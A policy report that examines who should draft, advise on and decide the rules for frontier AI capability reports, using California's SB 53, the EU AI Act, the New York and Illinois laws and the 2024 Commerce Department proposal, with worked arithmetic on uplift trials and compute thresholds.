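# Who should write the rules for reporting what AI models can do

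## What a capability report is and who might write its rules

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities and publish part of what they find. A capability report states which tests a developer ran, how it ran them and what the results were, and the developer may publish it or send it to a government. California and the European Union now require documents of roughly this kind, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that begin to apply in January 2027. The state laws contain almost nothing on how a developer must describe a test, and the EU act leaves much of that to later documents. Someone has to work out the details, and many of the people who know enough to do it stand to gain or lose from the result.

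### One claim and what a reader would need to know

A developer might release a model and report that it "does not meaningfully help" people carry out a laboratory procedure needed to make a biological weapon. To rely on that claim, a reader needs to know what test supports it (such as a written quiz or a trial with people working in a lab), which version of the model the developer tested, and which groups of people it compared.

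The version tested matters because developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests and often put filters around them. If the developer tested the version on sale and it refused every question, the result shows what the model usually does or is allowed to do. To test what the model can do, which is the purpose of a capability evaluation, the developer would have to switch off the refusals and filters or have testers try hard to get round them, because a refusal is poor evidence of inability if a patient user can talk the model out of it.

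Then there is the comparison. The usual term for "help" in this sense is uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

Suppose 20 biology students try the procedure with the model and 9 succeed (45%), while 20 others have only a search engine and 6 succeed (30%). The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the second group had only textbooks and 2 of them succeeded, the same model's uplift would be 35 points. The 15-point figure is also uncertain because the groups are small. A conventional 95% interval runs from roughly −15 to +45 points, so the data are about as consistent with a model that is useless for the task as with one that doubles a student's chances. "Does not meaningfully help" might therefore be an honest summary of a test that was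 too small to detect help. A reader can notice this only if the report gives the group sizes and the difference the developer chose, before the test, to count as meaningful.

A reporting standard is a shared rule on what a capability report must contain, when it is due and who receives it. In the invented case, it would require the developer to report the things just listed. That could let outsiders see how strong or weak the test was, but it would not make the test a good one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from a US civil-liberties group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

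The developer's bare sentence, with a short summary attached, could plausibly pass under a law that already applies, California's SB 53. The act, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It does not list the comparison group, the number of participants or the state of the safeguards during the test among the required contents. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith.

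The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that anyone could get, in substantially similar form, from a public source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). Applied to testing, this exclusion suggests a comparison group with a search engine and no chatbot. But the legislators were defining a harm rather than designing an experiment, and a developer could fairly say that the clause does not settle which comparison group to use.

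A threshold is a stated level of computing power or capability at which a reporting duty begins. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later modification by the developer. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10^25, a tenth of that. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter put the number of companies affected at between 5 and 15, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, reproduces on its AI Act website.

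Computing power is a crude stand-in for the ability to help with a virus. Its attraction is that a developer can work it out before training starts. A capability threshold would sit closer to the actual worry, but somebody would have to test the model to learn whether the duty to report on tests applied to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, the first set by January 2027, and the act steers it towards definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. All of this favours counting operations. (Developers also use "threshold" in their own safety policies, for a level of capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define those levels for itself and to publish its approach.)

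### Writing, testing, checking, enforcing

People debating AI reporting often treat four jobs as one: writing the reporting standard, running the tests, checking the report, and enforcing the duty to report. This report is about who should write the standard. In the invented case, the writer decides that every report must describe the comparison group. The tester recruits the students and watches them work. The checker goes through the records to see whether nine of them really succeeded, and the enforcer fines a developer that published no report or a false one.

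It is easy to assume that a law which provides for one of these jobs provides for the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California has an enforcer and no checker, so that compliance depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. That is an advocacy group arguing against a national copy of the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, takes a kinder view: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while the act empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. On the wording of the reporting provisions the critics seem closer to the mark. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they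 took part, and nothing there obliges it to let an outsider check the published results. (California passed separate legislation on outside assessors in 2026.)

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor's task is to establish whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and reports. An auditor could correctly find that the developer published its summary and followed its own procedures, without judging whether 20 students were enough. An audit against a weak reporting standard will also be weak, so it matters who writes the standard.

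The other jobs matter here because the same organisations do them. METR, a US non-profit that tests models for developers, has also drafted model text. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It covers what a "model report", the code's near-equivalent of a capability report, should contain. The draft is useful because METR has run such tests, but it also means that a tester is helping to shape what developers will need tests for. Individuals also move between organisations. According to the author list of *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. None of this is improper, and it is to be expected in a field this small. But a convener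 who asks only about current employers will miss many of these connections.

### Laws, codes, standards and guidelines

A reporting standard can take several legal forms. One is a law, which is binding and lets a public authority penalise breaches. Legislators vote on it, but other people often supply the ideas and the first draft. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to another California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed public disclosure of assessments of models that developers use internally, so summaries now go to the state in confidence. The act's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that.

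Statutes also let agencies write rules, so officials may decide much of the detail long after the vote. New York's act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. In the EU, the AI Act's *Article 53* (European Commission, official consolidated text) lets the Commission amend the annex that lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain.

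A code of practice sits between law and advice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the EU's code for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. A developer may decline to sign the code, but it must still meet the duties in the act that the code helps it to meet. The Commission has said that, for developers who sign, it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A developer that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. This gives a company with a product to sell a fairly strong reason to follow the experts' code.

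A formal standard comes from a standards body, such as ISO, IEC or CEN-CENELEC, which follows a set procedure of drafts, comments and votes. The standard isn't binding by itself, but it gains legal weight when a law refers to it, and how much depends on the wording of the reference. Under Article 53 of the EU act, a developer that complies with a harmonised standard (a European standard written to support EU legislation) is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The same article lets developers rely on the code only until such a standard is published. The code may therefore turn out to be an interim text, and different people would write the lasting one under different procedures. SB 53's reference to standards is much looser. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices"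 into its framework.

The last phrase in that quotation leaves room for the weakest kind of rule, the industry guideline, which companies or their associations write for themselves and may drop when they like. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, publishes technical reports of this sort. Guidelines tend to become stronger rules. California's legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, then made the practice a legal duty because not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. During the drafting of the EU code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with what leading companies had already publicly committed to. Such a comparison can show that a measure is feasible, but it can also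 lead drafters to require only what companies already do.

### The duties in force in 2026

Two of the four sets of duties already apply. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their assessment summaries by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, and must send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. In the EU, Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results and to give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request (some open-source models are exempt). *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires developers of models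 with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by standardised protocols, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. These EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, or a year later for models that were on the market before the duties began. New York's RAISE Act repeats California's list of report contents almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027; the governor signed its amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which gives a later date for the safety framework and the audit; the act sets that date at 1 January 2028.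 The Illinois clause on capability summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027, but it calls for assessments made under a framework that developers don't have to have until 2028.

### The parties

Developers know most about the tests, because they run most of them and have the unreleased versions of the models. They also bear the cost of reporting and any embarrassment it causes. Owners of large computing clusters, such as Microsoft and Amazon, can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not necessarily what the resulting model can do. A 2024 US proposal would have required cluster owners to report alongside developers.

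Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims. Examples include METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Academic groups overlap with them but depend on publications and grants. For instance, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models maintains HELM, a public set of tests that the Center for Democracy and Technology cites among academic guidance on assessment.

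Domain experts are specialists in the field where the harm would occur, such as virologists or weapons chemists. For the gravest cases, that field is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. SecureBio, a US non-profit, employs biologists who write tests of what models know about handling viruses. In the invented case, domain experts are the ones who could say whether the chosen procedure is a real obstacle for a weapon maker or a step any student could manage. Standards bodies bring a procedure that governments already recognise, and government measurement institutes such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bring experience in making measurements comparable. The origin of SB 53 suggests that advocacy groups may start work on the text before any of these.

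Governments receive the reports and also choose who helps shape the rules. After vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The European Commission appointed the independent chairs who led the writing of its code. New York's new office will also have to choose whom to consult if it uses its power to add reporting requirements. Under the act, the large developers will pay the office's running costs.

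## Splitting a reporting rule into decisions and matching each to a party

An office like New York's will find no single right list of parties to consult, because a reporting rule combines at least seven decisions: what triggers the duty, which harms a developer must test for, which methods count as a test, what the report must disclose, who receives it, how soon, and what result counts as alarming. A virologist can advise on which harms matter, and the owner of a computing cluster can advise on whether 10^26 operations is a sensible trigger, but neither can say much about the other's question.

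In SB 53, California's legislators set the trigger, the recipients and the deadlines, but largely left the methods and the definition of an alarming result to developers, who have the most to lose from such a result. Developers' own policies also leave them much discretion over testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores those policies, gave OpenAI's policy 25% for third-party replication of tests. OpenAI had committed to outside testing only when it judged that a release warranted it.

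### Who should develop the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, offers a method for deciding who should develop which tests. Developing a test here covers everything from working out how a model might contribute to a harm to writing the questions and the marking criteria. The method was not designed for reporting rules, and some of it doesn't transfer. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already argued that different parties are better placed to carry out different kinds of evaluation, and the memo adds a way of matching them.

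It describes four ways to organise the work. An AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models, such as Britain's) can develop a test itself. It is independent of the companies and can use classified information, but the work is expensive and does little to build expertise elsewhere. The institute can instead contract specialists to help develop the test, which adds their knowledge and still lets officials oversee the work, but takes some money and coordination. Institutes, foundations or companies can also give grants to outside groups that work independently. Several groups can then replicate each other's work and try unusual approaches, though officials have less control over quality and the public has less influence over the result. Finally, the AI companies can develop tests, voluntarily or under a legal mandate. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they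 have a conflict of interest and outsiders see little of the process.

To choose among the four, the abstract promises nine criteria; the section that sets them out numbers eight. Four of these depend on the risk:

- How rare is the subject expertise that the test needs?
- How sensitive is the information? Some work on weapons requires a security clearance, but Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating this. Much of the work on biological tests needs no clearance.
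- How urgent is the test? If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever is quickest should develop it.
- How well do the developer's incentives match the aim of preventing the harm? Where companies and third parties both have other incentives, government should do more.

The other four depend on the method:

- How much access to the model does the work require? It may be a lot if the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a malicious user could then retrain it.
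- What will development cost?
- What technical skill does it take, for instance in prompting a model so that it performs at its best?
- Could a public body verify that the finished test works? Good documentation and replication by other researchers make this easier.

The criteria apply in two steps. The first is to find the parties able to do the work, which in the memo's worked examples depends on skill, clearance and access to the model. The second is to decide which of those parties is suitable. That depends on who would be fastest or most efficient at producing a test that works, and who is independent enough given how much the harm matters. If a party's interests diverge from the public's, it also depends on whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

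Tests for a single type of harm can belong with different parties, as two of the memo's examples on biological weapons show. The first tests whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, and the testers can examine the model's internals and try to break its safeguards. The memo assigns this test to public bodies because it needs deep access and may need classified information. The second uses an uplift study to measure whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public. Clearance and deep access hardly matter for this test. The memo would have governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

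The 15 authors include staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both develop tests, and of the UK's institute, as well as a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and a vice chair for the EU code. The memo recommends public money for third-party evaluators and a larger role for institutes, which would benefit some of these employers. The argument may still be right, but a convener should know that it comes from inside the field. (The memo also cautions that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.)

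### What public bodies keep for themselves in other industries

The memo relies on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) for evidence on the role of government. Three people worked on both, so the memo applies the earlier paper but does not independently confirm it. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, and split each audit into three steps: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it.

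By their count, the regulator does all three in four regimes: cybersecurity at nuclear plants, aircraft safety, medical software and large online platforms. It does two of the three for the cybersecurity of government contractors. In the other four (power-grid cybersecurity, radio devices, company accounts and securities ratings), it only develops the standards, and private parties do the rest. The paper's summary differs slightly on radio devices, where it has the public body judging the private auditors.

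The memo concludes from this that public bodies, or auditors they appoint, do more of the collecting and judging where the risk is high and the information sensitive. Too much public involvement may make a regime less efficient. For someone setting up a rule-writing process, it is more useful to know that public bodies help develop the rules in at least eight of the nine regimes, including the four where they hand over everything else. They can share this work, as in nuclear cybersecurity, where every type of auditor, including the plants' own, helps develop the audit.

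Stein and colleagues explain the differences mainly by what they call criticality: how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. Regulators also do more where a few firms dominate the market. To compare industries, the researchers rated these and two further factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They used rough proxies, estimating uncertainty from the length of the relevant ISO standards, for example, and rarity of skill from salaries. Of the nine, company accounts and radio devices have the lowest average, 1.43, and nuclear cybersecurity has the highest, 2.66. Advanced AI gets a range from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the gap between those averages and extends above the highest. Conveners could therefore cite the comparison whether they think the risks of AI are modest or grave.

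The researchers also did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They describe who does what, and assume that a regime does well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. The near-universal role of public bodies in developing rules is therefore stronger evidence of what governments have found practical or politically necessary than of what produces good rules.

### Which criteria carry over to writing rules

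Subject expertise carries over, in smaller doses. A person who writes questions on handling viruses needs to know the laboratory work in detail. The author of a reporting rule needs to know which details a reader must have to judge the result. Sensitivity also carries over, but it bears mostly on what to disclose and to whom. (Whether officials can discuss the content of a rule in open session is a related problem, which depends on how much of it is classified.)

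The criterion about incentives matters more for rules than for tests. If a company develops an easy test, somebody else can develop a harder one, but an easy reporting rule that a company gets adopted covers every developer and every later test until someone amends it. Urgency deserves less weight than the memo gives it, because the quickest party will usually be whoever already has a finished draft, and organisations tend to prepare drafts on matters in which they have a stake.

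Access to the model matters little in choosing who should write a reporting rule, because nobody needs to examine a model's internals to require that a report name the version tested. Development cost doesn't matter either, since writing a rule is cheap next to running a laboratory trial. The relevant cost is that of complying, which falls on developers and gives them a fair claim to be heard. Technical skill matters for deciding on methods, but hardly at all for deciding who receives the reports.

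Verifiability means something different for a reporting rule than for a test. A public body can check a test by trying it on models whose abilities it already knows. It can apply a draft rule to reports that developers have already published to see what the rule would have caught, but it can't observe in advance how developers will write once they know the rule.

The memo has no criterion for authority, and a reporting rule needs one. Whether a 15-point rise in students' success rates is alarming depends partly on facts about weapons and partly on how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. Expertise doesn't settle the second part. Somebody has to be accountable for that judgment, preferably somebody whom voters or their representatives can remove. The memo's tests of who is "able" and who is "suitable" should therefore be followed by a third step that establishes who has the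 standing to decide.

### A worked example: reporting biological uplift

Suppose a government wants frontier developers to report how much their models help a person with some biology training, but no weapons experience, carry out steps towards making a dangerous pathogen. The table splits this rule into seven decisions. The drafter writes the text, advisers comment on it and supply evidence, and the decider can adopt or reject it and must defend the choice. The allocation is a judgement based on the criteria above, and a country with a strong safety institute might shift some of the drafting to the institute.

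| Decision | Who has the knowledge | Who has the conflict of interest | Draft | Advise | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Developers, cluster owners, academics who study computing trends | Developers near the line; cluster owners, who sell to them | Officials | Developers, cluster owners, academic groups | Legislature |
| Which biological tasks to test | Virologists and other domain experts, security agencies | Developers, who gain from a short list; evaluators with a test ready for one task | Domain experts with government specialists | Evaluators, developers | Government agency |
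| Which methods count | Evaluators, developers, academics who run trials | Developers; evaluators whose own method is a candidate | Academic groups with a measurement institute | Evaluators, developers, domain experts | Government agency |
| What the report must disclose | Academics and evaluators who read such reports; developers | Developers | Academic groups and evaluators | Developers on trade secrets, domain experts on hazards | Government agency |
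| Who receives it | Security officials, domain experts | Developers; the receiving agency, if it would rather not publish | Officials | Domain experts, advocacy groups, developers | Legislature |
| How soon | Developers, evaluators | Developers with a release date to meet | Officials | Developers, evaluators | Government agency |
| What result is alarming | Domain experts, statisticians | Developers; evaluators who depend on their business | Panel of domain experts and statisticians without developer funding | Evaluators, developers | Minister or agency head who answers to the legislature |

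Developers have relevant knowledge on most of these decisions but a conflict of interest on all seven, so the table limits them to advising. This is stricter than the memo, which would let companies develop some tests as long as others could verify them. The table is stricter because, as noted above, a bad rule is harder to replace than a bad test.

The decision on disclosure has a real precedent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Of its eight authors, two work at METR, two at SecureBio, two at the research organisation GovAI and one at Stanford, and one is independent. They consulted 23 experts, including some from frontier developers, so the companies advised on the standard but did not draft it. The checklist includes much of what the invented report left out: the exact version of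 the model, the safeguards active during the test, how the developer recruited the people whose performance serves as the comparison, and how uncertain the result is. If publishing a detail could help a malicious user, the developer may leave it out, give it to an independent third party such as a safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

The standard mainly covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for a model. It gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, so the drafters of this rule would have to write that part themselves. They could borrow from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which proposes disclosing who wrote a test's hardest questions, the writers' credentials and pay, and when the test was last updated. The paper would apply these duties to procedures and leave the live questions unpublished, because a question soon stops working as a test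 once it is published.

STREAM also shows the limits of what a group without public authority can do. A report that follows it must state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, but the developer chooses those results. McCaslin and colleagues say they address the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the interpretation of risk. An alarm level that binds every developer has to be set by a party with the authority to impose it.

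### Where the method runs into trouble

Splitting the rule helps only if the parties with the knowledge to make a decision are not the ones with a conflict of interest, and often they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the organisations dedicated to outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes, employ a few hundred people in total. Much of the remaining expertise is inside the developers. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind described working groups on reporting standards and on CBRN evaluations at the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. These groups would be natural sources of advice on the uplift rule, but every member company has a stake in it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that companies might prefer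 to do evaluation research themselves so that they can shape tests in their favour. It adds that paying third parties to do the work is only a partial solution, because companies may favour those who develop easier tests.

Making such a party an adviser is a reasonable precaution, but it does little if the officials who decide cannot tell good advice from slanted advice, because the adviser then effectively makes the decision. The memo's question about verification, whether the public body would notice, is the right one to ask here. If it would not, it needs staff who would before it needs more consultees. Stein and colleagues report that regulators in aviation, medical devices and other fields learned through continued access to companies' information and could write more standardised guidelines as a result. That suggests a table like the one above should change as officials learn.

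The criteria can also conflict, and the memo doesn't say how to weigh them. For the uplift study, it finds that several parties could do the work, then leaves the choice to decision-makers, based on how urgent they think the test is and how highly they rank the harm. Someone in a hurry might pick a developer, while someone worried about bias would pick an academic group, and both would have followed the method. Sensitivity and verification conflict too, because the more of a rule officials write in secret, even for good security reasons, the fewer outsiders can check it. Thurnherr and colleagues say the framework isn't detailed enough to serve as an algorithm.

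The sorting counts public bodies as independent, which is only roughly true. Stein and colleagues list politicisation, corruption and officials' hopes of later jobs with the companies as exceptions. An agency can also have its own interest in a particular rule. For instance, it may want reports kept confidential so that nobody asks why it failed to act on one. This is why the table has the legislature decide who receives the reports.

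The seven decisions also depend on each other, so a mistake in one can cancel good work on the rest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, a problem that good auditors could not have fixed.

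In the uplift rule, the tightest link is between the alarm level and the method. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it that would count as alarming. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.84 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real rise of that size. If a rise from 30% to 45% is alarming, the trial needs about 160 people in each group. If only a rise from 30% to 60% counts, about 40 are enough. (The groups of 20 in the invented case would reliably catch only a rise to about 70%.) A developer that argues for a higher alarm level is therefore also arguing for a trial a quarter of the size, whether or not it has this in mind. The memo calls uplift studies relatively cheap to develop, but running one with 320 people in a laboratory would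 not be cheap, and the developers' advice on methods will quite properly include the bill. It would be sensible to have the panel settle the alarm level before anyone prices the trial.

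## Developers and owners of large computing clusters

Officials can learn several things only from the companies, including what a 320-person trial would cost. A developer also knows what it plans to train next, how its unreleased models did in internal tests and how many staff hours a report takes. The owner of a large computing cluster knows who rents its machines and how much computing power they expect to need next year. When the US government proposed to collect information of this kind in 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, said it would have to come from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models and test them, the business staff who forecast customer demand, and the lawyers who support them all.

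Testers need some of this knowledge to measure a model accurately. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, one of the company's models, did better in simulated cyberattacks when the software around it condensed earlier steps so that it could keep track of a long task. An outside tester who left that feature out would underrate the model and might never find out.

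The same companies want a reporting rule that costs them little, protects their secrets and allows the methods they already use. They may also prefer a rule that rivals find harder to meet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wanted testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation before release. Such a rule would add little work for a company with a large testing department, but a competitor without one would have to build it. This motive is difficult to prove, because a company that feared its own models would ask for the same rule.

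Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind it applies to developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so start-ups would not bear the cost. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, replacing them with rules that a developer drafted.

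### The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had required the department to collect the information. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act for the legal power to make companies answer. This 1950 law lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

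BIS therefore had to explain why a developer's test results matter to the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment already build AI models into their products, so the government needs to know who is training the most capable models, and whether those models are reliable and hard to attack before anyone puts them in a weapon. BIS also argued that the government must prepare for adversaries who use the models, for instance to develop biological weapons, and so needs the results of tests for those uses. This last argument supports a capability report, but it is also the furthest from an ordinary industrial survey. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) used the legal basis to argue for a narrower rule, under which companies would hand over only records closely tied to national defence.

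The choice of law also limited who could read the reports, because the act bars the government from publishing information collected this way unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

Two activities would trigger the duty:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines.

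Every quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it planned either activity in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover training activities and their security, who owns and holds the model's weights, the results of "red-team" tests (structured attempts to find flaws or draw out harmful behaviour), and anything else that bears on safety or national security. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

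Of the seven decisions in a reporting rule, BIS fixed the trigger, the recipient and the timing, but not the test methods or alarm levels. A company's disclosures would depend mostly on a questionnaire that BIS would write and send later, so the text open for public comment did not include the real reporting standard. BIS had sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024, and according to Wilson Sonsini, major developers and computing providers had already answered it. They could therefore guess what the new questions would look like, which most other commenters presumably could not.

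### How large the thresholds are

A chip of the kind that developers used for training in 2024, such as Nvidia's H100, does about 10^15 operations a second. The cluster threshold therefore works out at

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or about 100,000 chips.

That is a theoretical maximum. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. A cluster exactly at the threshold would then do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and would reach the threshold for a training run in

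10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The two triggers don't always apply to the same project. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 145 days for the same run. The developer would have to report it, but the cluster's owner would have nothing to report. Whether a cluster crosses the threshold also depends on which chip speed counts, and the BIS proposal doesn't specify that. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and at the 8-bit speed, 50,000 chips are enough to cross the threshold.

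The method for counting operations in a training run can also determine whether a developer has to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and SIIA both recommended that BIS draw on a method from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. Officials need one consistent method, and developers are well placed to suggest it. But suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a model's first round of training and another 2 × 10^25 on later training that improves its reasoning. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the threshold, but if the method leaves out the second round, the developer has nothing to report. The proposal's definition of training covered both rounds, and CCIA wanted BIS to add a list of activities that would not count. Before adopting such a list or a counting method from developers, an agency should test it on a few cases like this one.

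### What the commenters asked for

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment. The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA wrote for industry. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, submitted *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. Two other groups, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Future of Life Institute, wanted BIS to collect more information. IAPS, a think tank, made its recommendations in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Chaudhry (2024) made five requests on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*.

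| Commenter | Timing | Confidentiality and sharing | Trigger | Who shapes the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Once or twice a year; 60 days to answer | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests; safer channel than email | Consistent counting, drawing on the Forum's method | Open consultation, with likely reporters closely involved |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Confidential; exempt from freedom-of-information requests | No request | Meetings with companies that may have to report |
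| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Collect as little as possible; isolated storage | The Forum's counting method | Industry, when BIS revises the survey |
| Center for Data Innovation | No request | No request | Performance instead of computing power | No request |
| IAPS | Extra reports between quarters | Share safety-critical information with other bodies | No request | A process with many kinds of stakeholder |
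| Chaudhry | One week for unforeseen behaviour | Confidential channel for workers | Add a registry of large collections of chips | BIS sets the categories of test data |

Timing was the trade associations' main concern, and the arithmetic above shows what their proposals would do. Suppose a developer with a 100,000-chip cluster decides on a training run just after the January notice, starts on 16 January and finishes on 14 February. If BIS sends its questions on the day it gets the next notice, the answers arrive as follows:

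| Schedule | Next notice | Answers due | Time since the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 30 days to answer | 15 April | 15 May | 3 months |
| Twice a year, 60 days to answer | 15 July | 13 September | 7 months |
| Once a year, 60 days to answer | 15 January | 16 March | 13 months |

Thirteen months is long enough for the developer to release the model and perhaps replace it before the government sees a test result. Companies plan runs of this size well ahead, so a run that starts at a few days' notice is an extreme case, but annual notices would miss planned runs too. With a six-month outlook, a notice in January covers activity only until mid-July. Six consecutive 29-day runs would fit in before the next notice, and BIS would first learn of them after they had ended. Notices twice a year would leave no such gap. Quarterly notices cover every date twice, which lets officials see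 when a plan has changed. The request for two notices a year is therefore much easier to defend than the Chamber's request for one, and none of the three associations proposed a longer outlook to make up for less frequent notices.

Even with quarterly reporting, unexpected capabilities can go unreported for months. If testers found in late April that a model was unexpectedly good at virology, the company might not have to report it until it answered the questions that followed its July notice. IAPS proposed letting BIS request reports outside the schedule, and Chaudhry wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of finding them.

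The associations argued for fewer reports because of the work involved. BIS had estimated this at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Each of the three associations divided this by 15 companies, got 333 hours and called it too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber read 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company, but it is the lowest average the estimate allows, because the same total spread over fewer companies means more hours for each. One employee could do 333 hours of work in about two months. If the true figure were ten times higher, a company would need about two full-time staff, which is not much for a business with 100,000 chips. The associations may still be right that the estimate was low, since their members had answered the earlier survey and BIS staff had not. An agency in this position should ask for the hours, broken down by task, before it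 accepts workload as a reason to collect less.

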